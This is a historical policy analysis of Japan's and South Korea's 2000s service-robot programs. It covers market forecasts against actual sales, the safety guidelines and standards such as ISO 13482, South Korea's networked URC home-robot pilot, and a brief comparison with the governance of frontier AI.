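# National Service-Robot Programs of the 2000s and What They Show About Governing Frontier AI

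## The Japanese and Korean robot programs in outline

In the 2000s the governments of Japan and South Korea set out to build an industry in service robots, which clean, carry, guide or help with care outside the factory. Both countries already used many robots to make cars and electronics. Their ministries expected the next market to be in homes, hospitals and nursing homes, and made developing it a national goal. Officials adopted market forecasts, paid for research and trials, began an ethics charter for robots and supported work on an international safety standard. The main efforts ran from 2001, when the Japan Robot Association (JARA), the manufacturers' body, published a long-range forecast, to 2014, when the first international safety standard for service robots appeared.

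### Out of the factory

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a service robot as one that does useful work for people or equipment outside industrial automation, and a personal-care robot as a service robot whose actions directly improve people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide for designers, describes three main types of personal-care robot: mobile servant robots that fetch things, physical assistant robots such as powered exoskeletons, and person carriers. The category depends on the robot's purpose, so an exoskeleton is a medical robot when it compensates for a patient's disability but a personal-care robot when it helps a nurse lift that patient. If a machine could fit more than one category, the manufacturer chooses by stating its intended use, and so influences which safety rules apply.

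Japanese officials defined robots much more broadly. The Robot Policy Committee (ロボット政策研究会, 2006), which advised the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), said that any intelligent machine with sensors, a control system and a drive could qualify, including some cars and household appliances. Anyone who compares a forecast with later sales needs to know which definition the forecaster used.

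Factory robots owe part of their success to the people who operate them. In its *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a "Robot Society" in the 21st Century* (2001), the Japan Robot Association noted that skilled technicians run these robots and can tell the manufacturer directly what they need. Ordinary consumers with no specialist knowledge would often operate future robots, and the association warned that this might hold back both development and sales.

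Factories also keep people out of the way. The Japanese Ministry of Labour's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972) has had a separate section on industrial robots since 1983. *National safety regulations*, by the equipment maker IDEC, explains that the employer must put up a fence or something equivalent where a worker might touch a running robot. South Korea has a similar rule, which Hyundai Robotics reproduces in *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*. Where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence, the employer must install a safety mat or an optical sensor instead.

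The main exception is "teaching", when a worker stands beside a live robot to program or adjust it. Employers give these workers special training. The Robot Policy Committee also described protective hardware, such as a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while the worker holds it with a moderate grip. If the worker lets go or clenches in alarm, the robot stops.

Little of this applies in a home. Personal-care robots usually move among people without a fence, and their tasks often consist of touching someone. They also make some decisions without a human command. ISO gives the example of a robot that fetches objects for older people at home. It is 1.5 meters tall, weighs 150 kilograms, travels at up to one meter per second and lifts no more than two kilograms. To keep the risks manageable, ISO assumes flat floors with no steps and rules out knives and very hot objects. A household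 with a staircase or a busy kitchen would have trouble meeting those conditions.

A robot also no longer has to stop to reach a safe state. It may instead slow down as a person comes nearer, or steer around them. Because some contact is intended, the designer has to distinguish it from accidental contact, keep the intended forces below the level that causes pain or discomfort, and prevent collisions and clamping.

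Some service robots raise these problems more than others. *World Robotics* (2025), the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), distinguishes consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and run safely, from professional service robots, such as machines for cleaning public places, which need a trained operator. Japanese officials expected professional robots to sell first because their benefits were easier to measure.

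### Why the two governments chose robots

Takahashi (2007), who headed METI's industrial machinery division, made the official Japanese case for robots. Robots might extend what people can do, as cars and computers had, and demand for them might then grow as rapidly. Japan had an unusually strong base of parts makers, which suited a product that combines motors, sensors, materials and software. The country was also aging faster than any other, and labor shortages were expected in nursing care as well as in manufacturing and construction.

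Japan's labor force had been shrinking since 1999, and the Robot Policy Committee cited an estimate that deaths exceeded births by about 10,000 in 2005. *次世代ロボット産業* (2009), a report on next-generation robots by a research center for the Chubu industrial region (中部産業・地域活性化センター), quoted a projection that two in five people would be elderly by 2050.

The other worry was slow growth. Japan had 42% of the world's working industrial robots at the end of 2004, but that market had grown only modestly since the 1990s. Annual sales of all other robots combined were about ¥7 billion, compared with ¥577 billion for industrial robots. The Japan Robot Association had argued in 2001 that industrial policy should include support for the robot industry to make Japan more competitive.

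It was less clear how much the existing strength would help. In the same document, the association rated Japan as competitive in manufacturing robots but only average in welfare robots, where it put Europe ahead. It rated none of Japan, the United States, or Europe as competitive in household robots, even though it expected the home to become the largest market.

After the financial crisis of the late 1990s, South Koreans expected their government to revive the economy with new industries, according to Ahn and Shin (안 and 신) in *로봇역사문화연구 (3)*, a 2020 history of one of the programs. The country's service-robot firms were small, so the state took the lead. In 2003 it named intelligent robots one of its "next-generation growth engines".

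*산업자원부 지능형로봇산업 발전전략* (Lee and Park, 이 and 박, about 2004) sets out the industry ministry's strategy. Lee ran the ministry's robot project, so this is a promoter's account. The strategy was meant to help South Korea reach a national income of $20,000 a head sooner. Its targets for 2013 were 15% of the world robot market and third place in the industry. It relied on the country's strength in information technology, its broadband network and its many small technology firms. Lee and Park also counted standardized apartment blocks as an advantage, because a robot that could find its way around one flat could presumably do the same in another.

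The Korean strategy also lists aging, along with loneliness, disaster relief and the cost of private tutoring. Such a varied list suggests that the planners first wanted a robot industry and then looked for uses for it. The Japanese record shows some of the same pattern. The Robot Policy Committee admitted that earlier policy had centered on research projects, many only loosely connected to what users needed, and it proposed to start from the market instead.

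### Ministries and agencies

METI led Japan's robot policy. Its funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), commissioned and managed the larger projects, and JARA represented the manufacturers. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, worked on robots and ways to test them. Other ministries had their own projects, including fruit-picking robots at the agriculture ministry and networked robots at the communications ministry. The labor ministry, not METI, was responsible for workplace safety, including the rules for factory robots.

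South Korea split the field among three ministries. Lee and Park give the division and the yearly budgets:

- The Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy, called the industry ministry from here on because it changed its name several times, was to turn robots into products. It took home robots, advanced factory robots and disaster robots, with 6.7 billion won a year for its main project.
- The Ministry of Information and Communication took robots that depended on the network. Its 27 billion won a year went to what became the Ubiquitous Robotic Companion (URC), a plan for cheap home robots that left most of their computing to servers.
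- The Ministry of Science and Technology took basic technology, robots for extreme environments and robots for older people. It had 10 billion won a year for a ten-year project.

The three ministries' work overlapped more than it appears, since all of them ended up with robots meant to help people in daily life. Lee and Park themselves listed conflict between ministries over research among the country's weaknesses. Kim Moon-sang, who directed the science ministry's project, told Ahn and Shin that the work could have been divided more efficiently if he had known the other two projects were coming. In October 2004 the government moved his project to the industry ministry because it saw robots as a technology that makes money. The industry ministry pressed for results that companies could use immediately. Kim found this pressure awkward for basic research but useful later, when the ministry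 backed trials with companies.

### Four instruments and their legal force

The Japanese and Korean robot programs were industrial strategies, meaning government plans to build up a chosen industry with money, targets, laws and public purchasing. The four instruments that matter most here are the market forecast, public money for research and trials, South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter, and the safety standard ISO 13482. METI's 2004 strategy for new industries drew on JARA's work and forecast a domestic robot market of about ¥6.2 trillion by 2025. The South Korean government began drafting the charter, a code of conduct for robot makers and users, in 2007.

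METI's program combined public funding with safety work at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi. It put cleaning, security, childcare and reception robots on the site, along with intelligent wheelchairs. A special committee reviewed each maker's safety specification, staff monitored the remaining risks, and the makers took out insurance. The exposition ran for six months without a robot accident. That is a good result, though an exhibition with attendants on hand is a much easier setting than a private home.

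Rules for robots came in several forms, and they differ a great deal in force.

A guideline is published advice that carries no penalty of its own, though it can shape what a careful company does, and a court or a buyer may take notice of it. The Japan Times article *robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006) reported in May that METI planned to call for ample sensors, soft lightweight materials and emergency shut-off buttons on service robots. The word "comply" made the plan sound stricter than a guideline is. METI meant to finish the guidelines by the end of that year, but they were still a draft when *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007) appeared the following April, and the ministry issued them later in 2007. Takahashi explained the reasoning behind them: no product is free of risk, users accept some risk in return for a benefit, and the maker must reduce the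 danger in the design and then guard against what remains. Japan still uses guidelines of this kind, such as *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), the AI Safety Institute's guide to evaluating the safety of robots that run on AI.

A standard is an agreed technical document used to check products. At ISO, technical committees draft each standard and national member bodies vote on it, with approval requiring at least 75% of the votes cast (ISO 2012, foreword). ISO published ISO 13482, on the safety of personal-care robots, on February 3, 2014 (ISO 2014). Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract gives them legal effect. The Korean workplace rule, for example, makes special provision for robots that the labor minister accepts as meeting Korean or international standards.

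Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or its maker meets a standard. When a Japanese non-profit, the Safety Engineering Laboratory (安全工学研究所), assessed a service robot in 2005, it found no precedent worldwide and asked German research and certification bodies for advice. It then checked the maker's safety process and the remaining risks, and called the result an appraisal because there was no standard to certify against. A standard and test methods were later put in place, and Japan's Robot Safety Center had certified seven robots by the time of AIST's *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards*.

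The value of a certificate also depends on who issues it. The Robot Policy Committee looked at Japan's SG mark for consumer goods, for which one association wrote the standards, certified the products and handled compensation. Critics doubted that such an arrangement could be neutral.

A statute is a law that a parliament passes, and it binds everyone it covers. Ministries can issue binding ordinances under it, as Japan's labor ministry did for factory robots. Home robots had no comparable rules in the mid-2000s. Lee and Park found that South Korea had a full set of safety standards for industrial robots but no laws or institutions for home robots. Still, general product liability already applied in Japan, and the Robot Policy Committee thought a robot maker's risk of a lawsuit was about the same as a car or appliance maker's. Courts and insurers lacked experience with machines that move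 on their own and have no standard method of operation. South Korea passed a robot statute, the Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act, in 2008.

METI had a commercial reason to fill the gap. Its *ロボットと共存する安全安心な社会システムの構築に向けて* (2010), a set of slides on living safely with robots, argued that care robots would not spread if left to the market, because nobody had established the technology or the criteria for keeping people safe. NEDO's project of 2009 to 2013 paid for work on both. In Japan, then, safety work was part of promoting robots, and the same ministry was responsible for both.

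Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The robot programs are worth comparing with today's industrial strategies for AI because both combine public money and ambitious targets with guidelines, standards and statutes. A personal-care robot is defined by what it does and for whom, so a committee can list the hazards of carrying a person or handing over a cup, but no single use defines a frontier model. A model counts as frontier because of how capable it is compared with other models, so the group changes with each new release.

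The main dates of the robot programs are these:

| Date | Country or body | Name |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | Japan | JARA technology strategy and forecast |
| 2003 | South Korea | Next-generation growth engines |
| May 2004 | Japan | New Industry Creation Strategy |
| 2004 | South Korea | Ubiquitous Robotic Companion |
| 2005 | Japan | World Exposition, Aichi |
| May 2006 | Japan | Robot Policy Committee report |
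| 2007 | Japan | Next-generation robot safety guideline |
| 2007 | South Korea | Robot Ethics Charter (drafting begins) |
| 2008 | South Korea | Intelligent Robots Act |
| 2009–2013 | Japan | NEDO project on personal-care robots |
| February 2014 | ISO | ISO 13482 |

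## Market forecasts and what happened

In May 2001, just after Japanese robot production had peaked at ¥660 billion a year, the Japan Robot Association published a technology strategy with a table that shaped much of what officials in both countries later said about the robot market. The association estimated the 2010 and 2025 market sizes of five fields it thought deserved priority. The bottom row adds up the association's figures.

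| Field | 2010 (¥ billion) | 2025 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 850 | 1,400 |
| Bio-industries | 90 | 360 |
| Public sector, such as disaster response | 290 | 990 |
| Medical and welfare | 260 | 1,100 |
| Home | 1,500 | 4,100 |
| Total | 2,990 | 7,950 |

The home market makes up half the total in both years. Factories bought nearly all the robots sold in 2000, and the association expected the factory market to grow by less than 3% a year until 2010. Most of the forecast growth therefore had to come from products that companies had barely begun to sell.

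The association also defined the market it was forecasting broadly. "Robot technology" meant any intelligent system that uses robot techniques to do something useful, and the home category included education, communication tools and household equipment. The association gave market sizes without unit sales, prices or ranges, so readers could not tell what would have to happen in Japanese homes for the forecasts to come true.

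### The growth rate behind the home forecast

*Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004), an article in the journal of a Japanese government research institute, reprinted the forecast. According to the article, Sony's robot dog AIBO opened the home-robot market in 1999, and by 2003 the market was worth about ¥5 billion a year.

To grow from ¥5 billion in 2003 to ¥1.5 trillion in 2010, sales had to increase 300-fold in seven years. That required growth of roughly 126% a year, or doubling about every ten months. The association expected growth of only about 7% a year between 2010 and 2025.

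Japan's earlier boom in industrial robots was much slower than the one forecast for home robots. The Japan Robot Association's anniversary history puts industrial robot production at under ¥5 billion in the early 1970s and ¥300 billion in 1985. Counting from 1972, production grew by about 37% a year, or slightly more. If home robots had grown at 37% a year from 2003, they would have reached about ¥45 billion in 2010, or 3% of the forecast.

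The 2001 strategy itself contained reasons for doubt. The association estimated that university research took ten years or more to reach industry. It listed obstacle avoidance, awareness of surroundings through three-dimensional vision, and multi-fingered hands among the techniques still confined to the laboratory, and a general home helper would presumably need all three. It also admitted that robot makers had grown suspicious of robotics research because markets they had once expected never appeared.

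### Later Japanese forecasts

In 2004 METI forecast a market of ¥6.2 trillion by 2025, less than the association's ¥8 trillion, and the ministry was still using its figure five years later. In March 2009 a METI panel predicted that robots would provide day care and nursing in Japanese households within five years. According to The Japan Times, officials said care would probably account for ¥4.2 trillion of the ¥6.2 trillion.

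The ¥4.2 trillion forecast is hard to reconcile with the 2001 table, which had only ¥1.1 trillion for all of medicine and welfare. It is close to the association's figure for the home, so the officials may have been counting all household robots as care robots. They gave the number while arguing for NEDO's 2009 safety project, so by then they were using the forecast to justify spending on safety as well as on robots.

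A government survey in fiscal 2010 produced a new forecast based on actual sales. Dentsu's *Toward 2020* (2015), the advertising company's interview with the METI official Kazuyuki Imazato, reports that the survey put the domestic market at about ¥900 billion and expected it to grow to ¥9.7 trillion by 2035. The 2001 table had forecast almost ¥3 trillion for 2010. On these figures, the market had reached less than a third of its forecast size, and the largest sums were now expected ten years later than before.

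Official forecasts for 2025 also fell. In 2014, Hu's *Japan promoting service robots* reported NEDO's forecasts of ¥2.65 trillion for service robots and ¥1.58 trillion for industrial robots. The service figure was about 60% below the ¥6.55 trillion that the association had forecast for its four fields outside manufacturing. Officials still expected the service market to overtake the industrial market by 2025. In the 2015 interview, Imazato said the service sector was projected to grow about twentyfold by 2020 and manufacturing to double.

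### South Korea's targets

Korean writers cited the Japanese forecasts inaccurately. Cho (조훈, 2004), the secretary-general of a Korean robot industry association, wrote in *지능형로봇*, an article on intelligent robots, that the Japanese association expected a domestic market of about ¥8 trillion in 2010. The Japanese association had forecast ¥3 trillion for 2010 and ¥8 trillion only for 2025. A table in Cho's article, taken from another Japanese source, also contradicts his text, putting total demand in 2010 at about ¥3.6 trillion.

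Someone probably attached the 2025 figure to 2010 by mistake, although Cho's number could also have come from the Japanese association's earlier vision for 2010. Cho expected that by 2010 intelligent robots would be as much a part of daily life as mobile phones and would keep single and older people company.

Cho's article also gives conflicting figures for the world market for intelligent robots in 2010, with $100 billion in the text and about $24 billion in a table. In the table, South Korea has 15% of the market after increasing its production by 167% a year from 2004.

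The government aimed for 15% of the world market by 2013. The trade magazine *Journal of Korean Electronics* (2007) puts the country's share in 2004 at 3% and lists the figures that accompanied the target: ₩30 trillion of production, $20 billion of exports and 100,000 new jobs. By 2020 every household was to have at least one robot.

The magazine also gives ₩100 trillion for 2020, in one place as the size of the domestic market and in another as the direct and indirect effect on production, which would include suppliers' output. The domestic market figure comes with a 10% share of the world market, lower than the country's target for 2013. The planners seem to have chosen a large round number before deciding what it measured.

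The existing Korean market was worth about ₩200 billion, mostly from factory robots. Reaching ₩100 trillion by 2020 would have required growth of about 61% a year for 13 years. The magazine was optimistic partly because of a forecast, which it credits to the Japanese association, that robots would overtake the car industry around 2020. That forecast contradicts the 2001 strategy. The association put Japanese car production in 1997 at ¥39.5 trillion, about five times what it expected from all kinds of robots combined in 2025.

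### Actual sales

Japanese makers produced ¥945 billion of robots in 2025, according to the Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications*. That is 12% of the ¥7.95 trillion in the 2001 table, but the totals cover different things. The production figure covers robot arms and the machines that mount components on circuit boards, and evidently leaves out robot vacuums, since only 282 of the 37,816 robots shipped within Japan went to customers known to be outside manufacturing.

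The manufacturing forecast of ¥1.4 trillion is a fairer comparison for the ¥945 billion. Japanese makers reached about two-thirds of that forecast, but exports made up almost four-fifths of their shipments by value. Domestic shipments came to ¥204 billion, so if the association meant sales within Japan, makers reached 15% of the forecast.

The Japan Robot Association surveys service robots separately, but its annual report, *2025年度 事業報告書* (2026), mentions the survey without giving a market total. World sales allow a rough test of the ¥4.1 trillion home forecast. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) records nearly 20.1 million consumer robots sold worldwide in 2024. Even if Japanese households had bought all of them, they would have had to pay an average of about ¥204,000 each to spend ¥4.1 trillion.

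The International Federation of Robotics collects its figures by asking more than 900 companies for their sales, so it misses any that do not answer (*World Robotics 2025*, 2025). No plausible number of missing companies would make the forecast accurate.

Japan's robot market could easily pass the forecast ¥8 trillion if the total included cars, some of which METI's Robot Policy Committee was willing to count as robots. But the forecasters were describing machines that would help around the house and look after older people, and those would still be missing.

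Businesses have bought service robots in growing numbers. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). For 2024, the federation recorded more than 42,000 robots for hospitality and 25,000 for professional cleaning. Much of the market is for robots that move goods, which are very different from the home helpers in the early forecasts.

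Invest Korea, the government's investment agency, put sales of manufacturing robots in South Korea at ₩2.86 trillion in 2020, the year of the ₩100 trillion target, and expected ₩3.1 trillion for 2024. The 2020 sales of manufacturing robots were less than a tenth of the ₩30 trillion that the government had wanted from all robots by 2013.

Service robots, parts and software add to the total, but they cannot have closed the gap to ₩100 trillion. Samil PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, cites an official survey of 2,500 robot companies in the early 2020s. Only 161 of them made personal service robots, while 1,419 made parts and software. Adding up the sales of all these companies would count some components twice, once when the parts maker sells them and again when the finished robot is sold.

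Even so, the industry's total would fall far short of ₩100 trillion. Only 79 companies had robot sales of ₩10 billion or more. If every smaller company had sold the maximum for its size band, their combined sales would have been about ₩5.9 trillion. The 79 largest would then have had to average ₩1.2 trillion each to make up the rest.

### Why vacuum cleaners sold and home helpers did not

The robot vacuum was the only home robot that quickly found a mass market. The American company iRobot had sold more than a million Roombas by the end of 2005, according to the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards (기술표준원, 2006). South Koreans bought about 6,000 robot vacuums of all makes in 2004 and an estimated 30,000 in 2005, and the agency expected sales of more than 50,000 in 2006.

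By 2024, robots for household chores made up 97% of the consumer robots in the International Federation of Robotics' count, or about 19.5 million machines. The federation recorded only 536 robots for care at home, a category that excludes machines sold to nursing homes and hospitals.

Much of the explanation is that a robot vacuum cleaner needs very little information about its surroundings. The Korean agency describes the simplest method, in which the robot moves around the room at random like a billiard ball, turning whenever it bumps into something. Given enough time, it will probably cover the whole floor, so it needs only a cheap bump sensor, with no map and no way to identify what it has hit. More expensive models kept track of where they had been, which saved time but required better sensors and software.

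The early Roomba weighed 2.7 kilograms, and missing a corner was harmless. It cost about $200 in the United States and around ¥40,000 by mail order in Japan, while Electrolux's rival model sold there for ¥290,000. Owners also did some of the work. The Korean agency said the robots cleaned much better if someone first picked up toys and other small objects. Komatsu thought that robot pets sold partly on curiosity, which would fade, while people bought a vacuum cleaner because it was useful.

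Buyers expected too much of even this simple product because it was called a "robot". The Korean agency reported that they often demanded refunds over small complaints when nothing was broken. It attributed 60% of the problem to mechanical faults and 40% to disappointment.

A general helper has to do far more. According to Komatsu, it must move through rooms that nobody has arranged for it, recognize what is there, notice changes and decide what to do next, all without hurting anyone or needing a person standing by to help. Honda's walking robot ASIMO ran for about 30 minutes on a battery. Komatsu also cited an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that a $1,000 computer of the time had about as much image-processing power as a lizard.

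Adding abilities to a robot also makes it more expensive. Imazato asked how many people could afford a ¥10 million care robot full of advanced sensors and motors, and preferred a ¥100,000 suit that supports the wearer's back while lifting. The Korean trade magazine reported that small companies kept postponing service robots because an unreliable product that failed to sell could put them out of business.

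Imazato also attributed Japan's slow progress to a lack of common safety rules, without which companies had told METI they could not take on large projects. This may partly explain why an American company did so well with robot vacuum cleaners while, in 2003, Hitachi and Matsushita were still two or three years from selling theirs. It explains the absence of home helpers less well, since companies everywhere failed to sell them. Common safety rules may have been necessary for a mass market, but they were not enough to create one. ISO 13482 has provided such rules since 2014, and ten years later the worldwide count of home care robots was still in the hundreds.

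### Predictions or arguments for money

The forecasters may well have believed these numbers. The Japan Robot Association had been making long-term forecasts since the mid-1970s, including one for personal robots in fiscal 1990. In the early years it based them on detailed surveys of makers, users and research institutes. Its members had also seen industrial robots grow from almost nothing into a large business, so they had some reason to think this could happen again.

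The 2001 forecast for factories was also cautious. An association that only wanted to impress ministers could have made a bolder one. Japan's population aged as expected. When sales fell short, officials lowered their forecast for service robots in 2025, as honest forecasters should.

South Koreans also had reasons to be confident. The trade magazine pointed out that the country had started late in steel, cars and telecommunications but had become strong in all three.

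The association, however, represented companies that stood to gain. In the strategy that contained the 2001 forecast, it also asked the government for research programs with practical results, tax benefits for robot users, deregulation and public-sector research that would create new markets. Since 1972, it has repeatedly requested subsidies and tax measures alongside its forecasts. According to its 2026 annual report, it took three tax requests to the governing Liberal Democratic Party in November 2025, and two succeeded at least in part.

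Komatsu similarly used the forecast to argue that public bodies should place large orders for robots or subsidize purchases. But Komatsu also warned of disappointment across society if researchers failed to produce robots of real benefit.

*Journal of Korean Electronics* reported in 2007 that hopeful market forecasts and government encouragement had made it easier for South Korean robot companies to attract investment, which kept them going while their losses grew. Yujin Robot, one of the best known, had an operating loss of ₩900 million in 2005, ₩2.3 billion in 2006 and ₩2.5 billion in the first half of 2007. The magazine also complained that some companies and laboratories had come to like state support and were presenting themselves as robot developers to get a share of it.

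The Korean figures are easier to judge, because the government presented most of them as targets, including the 15% share and a robot in every home. We can learn little from them about what officials thought would happen if the government did nothing.

The Japanese forecast is a more mixed case. The association could base its factory figure on decades of sales, but hardly any home robots had been sold. It probably did believe that home robots were coming, but it had very little basis for saying that they would be worth ¥1.5 trillion by 2010, and its members had every reason to prefer a large number.

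## South Korea's networked home robots

The information ministry's Ubiquitous Robotic Companion (URC) had the largest budget of the robot programs that South Korean ministries ran in 2004. It produced four home robots, tested them with several hundred families, and ended in 2008. Oh Sang-rok, an engineer at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, managed the program for the ministry from September 2003 to February 2008. *로봇역사문화연구 (2)*, a history by Lee and Shin (이 and 신), gives the fullest account and includes a long interview with Oh from September 2019.

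### Budgets and ownership

Oh recalled that before 2003 almost every ministry had a project with "robot" in its title, but that together these projects cost less than ₩10 billion a year. By 2004 there were four larger programs. Lee and Park list each program's period and yearly budget, and the last column is the product of the two.

| Ministry | Program | Period | ₩ billion a year | Planned total (₩ billion) |
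|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Networked service robots (URC) | 2004–2008 | 27 | 135 |
| Science | Robots to support daily life | 2003–2012 | 10 | 100 |
| Industry | Intelligent robots | 2004–2011 | 6.7 | 54 |
| Industry | Personal robots | 2001–2010 | 5 | 50 |

The four programs together had a budget of almost ₩49 billion a year, about five times what Oh remembered from before 2003. The information ministry had 55% of the money, although the government had put the industry ministry in charge of robots.

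This odd arrangement came out of a dispute. According to Lee and Shin, the industry ministry regarded robots as its territory and objected when the information ministry announced a robot program. The information ministry thought that robots and communications technology now belonged together. Oh met with senior figures from both sides for days until they agreed that the industry ministry would lead and the information ministry would develop robots that relied on communications technology. URC was the result. Putting a robot's computing on a network was a sensible way to make it cheaper, but it also gave the information ministry a reason to be in the field.

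The industry ministry wanted separate machines for factories, homes and professional users, while the information ministry thought of a robot as another information terminal, one that could move and download new functions. The information ministry modeled its plan on CDMA, a mobile phone technology that South Korean companies had commercialized in close cooperation with the state. Under this plan, the government would open a first market, and companies would then compete to improve the service.

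The settlement left a good deal of overlap. An internet-connected robot in someone's living room was both a home robot, which belonged to the industry ministry, and a networked one. The government divided the work again in December 2005. The industry ministry would look for a product that people badly wanted, and the information ministry for a service that companies could charge for. Oh co-wrote a 2007 review of URC, *네트워크 로봇 산업 현황 및 발전 방향* (Kang 강기원, Park 박진우 and colleagues), which still called for closer coordination and predicted more duplication as other ministries took up robots.

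Having one ministry in charge did not guarantee coordination. By 2007 the industry ministry had six robot projects costing about $40 million a year, according to *State of R&D Projects for Intelligent Robots* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2007). Of the two largest, one focused on products and the other, taken over from the science ministry, on technology. Park and colleagues urged the ministry to connect the two.

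### How the network replaced the robot's computer

A service robot has to sense its surroundings, decide what to do, and move. A stand-alone robot is expensive because it carries the hardware and software for all three. In the URC design, as Ji, Kim and Kim describe it, a central computer handled sensing and processing, and the robot only had to move. In practice, the robot still needed a camera, microphones and some other sensors to collect data.

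Kang-Hee Lee and Kyoungsu Oh (2012), in *Ubiquitous Robot and Its Realization*, explain the system through a version that Samsung built. It worked roughly like this:

1. A small program on the robot makes its parts, such as the wheels, available to the server as separate services. A PC in the same home can offer its webcam in the same way.
2. Someone gives the robot an order, and the robot sends the sound, along with images or other sensor data, to the server over the home's broadband connection.
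3. The server works out what the person said and what is in the room. It can combine this with data from other sensors in the home, and then choose a task.
4. The server sends commands back, and the robot drives, speaks or plays something. The server can also add weather, traffic reports or news, which a robot could not obtain alone.

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory, wrote the main server software. Kim's *Development of the Infra System for URC Service* describes software designed to serve at least 400 users simultaneously in real time. That would have been enough for the later pilot if fewer than half the families used their robots at once.

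Oh argued for the design mainly on price. In New Atlas' *Intelligent network based robots on the market in 2005* (2004), he said that competing directly would have been a "debacle" because Japan had such a long lead in advanced robots. South Korea would instead make robots that ordinary people could afford, and "the answer was to go online". The plan then included three models. A 50-centimeter robot for about ₩500,000 would read books aloud, a larger one for around ₩1 million would clean and order pizza, and a meter-tall one for ₩2 million to ₩3 million would offer health programs. Oh later settled on a "national robot" in the ₩1 million range (under ₩2 million) and expected the market to open up at that price.

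The ministry set ambitious technical goals for these modestly priced robots. By 2007 they were to recognize their owners' voices and map their surroundings. By 2011 they were to notice and respond to people's needs, for example by suggesting medicine to an owner who looked ill, and by 2015 they were to be self-aware.

A server can take over a robot's computing, but the motors and batteries have to stay on the robot, so the network did little to lower the cost of a machine that could lift or fetch things. Hearing also depended partly on hardware in the robot. Ji and colleagues put several microphones on the robot to try to identify speakers from across a room, where noise and distance degrade the sound.

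The network connection also brought new risks. New Atlas lists delays, congestion and unreliable service among the unsolved problems. Oh worried most about hacking and viruses, which could make the robots "wreak havoc on people", so the designers planned to keep some safety checks on the robots themselves.

### The 2006 pilot

The ministry had planned to start with 100 homes, but the first field test, from October to December 2005, reached 64, according to Lee and Oh. They considered it a success because it showed that an external server could take over some of a robot's functions and so simplify its construction. The next trial would address whether anyone would buy such a robot.

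In October 2005 the ministry launched the National Robot Project. Fifteen companies and ETRI joined. The telecommunications company KT ran the service, and smaller firms made most of the robots. KT and the robot makers finished the service plan in January 2006, the makers had four prototypes by June, and the finished products came out in October. The ministry did not issue the first version of its common software standard until December, when the robots were already in use.

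Kang and colleagues describe the four products. iRobi-Q, made by Yujin Robot, gave the news and weather, kept a family's schedule, and offered learning activities for children. Roboid also taught children and could handle email and radio. Genibo was a robot dog that expressed emotions and read out the news. Only Netoro cleaned the floor. All four let their owners monitor the home.

In July 2006 Oh announced a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens, with robots priced at $1,000 to $2,000, according to UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006). The actual trial was somewhat smaller. Kang and colleagues report 850 robots in kindergartens and in homes around Seoul, Daegu and Gwangju, plus 20 larger robots at six public sites such as airports, stations and post offices. Lee and Oh report about 900 households and kindergartens. The 850 figure is probably better, since it comes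 from the people running the trial at the time.

Accounts of the trial's length differ too. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea to test mobile phone controlled guard robots* reported that it was due to run from September to December. Lee and Shin say that it lasted three months from October 2006. But Lee, Seo and Kim (이승익, 서범수 and 김중배, 2007), who worked on the robots' control software at ETRI, described it in *지능형 서비스 로봇을 위한 유비쿼터스 환경과 제어구조* as still going on in 2007, so at least some families probably kept their robots for longer.

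The best evidence about users comes from *기대된 사용 용이성, 지각된 유용성 및 시스템품질이 개인용 로봇 수용에 미치는 영향*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (김유정, 이형석 and colleagues). They surveyed 1,000 households in the pilot, asking about expectations in September 2006 and about experience in April 2007, and received 498 usable replies. People who found the robot useful were much more likely to want to use it. Expecting it to be easy to use increased people's desire to use it only indirectly, by making them more inclined to see it as useful. People who expected it to be easy to use also tended to be more disappointed by its quality.

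These results cover only what distinguished keen users from reluctant ones, and they exclude half the households. Wanting to use a robot already in the living room is also weaker evidence of demand than buying one.

Kang and colleagues drew encouraging conclusions from the program, citing 122 intellectual property rights obtained in 2006, up from 29 in 2004, and 26 transfers of technology to companies. These figures measure research activity, however, and their list of remaining problems is more informative about the market. Consumers still thought the robots were expensive. There were far too few services, and outside companies had no tools for making more. Speech recognition and the robots' awareness of their surroundings were not yet good enough for everyday life.

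### The merger and the distribution scheme

The information ministry planned a second round of the National Robot Project and a second pilot for 2007. In 2008 the government abolished the ministry and merged its robot work into the industry ministry, and URC stopped. Oh told Lee and Shin that the technology was unfinished and that his team had been about to start serious work on its market strategy. Communications researchers, who had wanted to try the new idea, lost much of their momentum.

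The government kept funding service robots. In 2010 it set aside money for early trials, and officials asked Oh to design what became the market-creating robot distribution scheme. The scheme's budget for 2011, its first year, was ₩31 billion, more than URC's planned budget for any year. Oh divided the scheme into robots for consumers and robots for public bodies. Only companies that already had a prototype and could start production immediately were eligible, because the scheme was meant to get finished robots to users. By 2019 it had supported 145 projects involving 635 companies and institutions.

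South Korea still has a program of this kind, now under the Intelligent Robots Act. The state robot agency's rules for distributing robots, *지능형로봇 보급 및 확산사업 관리지침* (2026), date from January 2020, and the agency revised them for the eleventh time in February 2026.

In 2019, Oh put the government's total investment in robots at more than ₩1 trillion over 15 years, or about ₩67 billion a year. URC's planned budget was less than 14% of the total, so the figure is weak evidence about URC in particular. Oh wanted researchers to ask what they had contributed to their field, officials to ask what the money had achieved, and companies to ask whether they could survive on their own. He judged that the country had built up basic capabilities and had some promising companies, but that the investment had not yet paid off.

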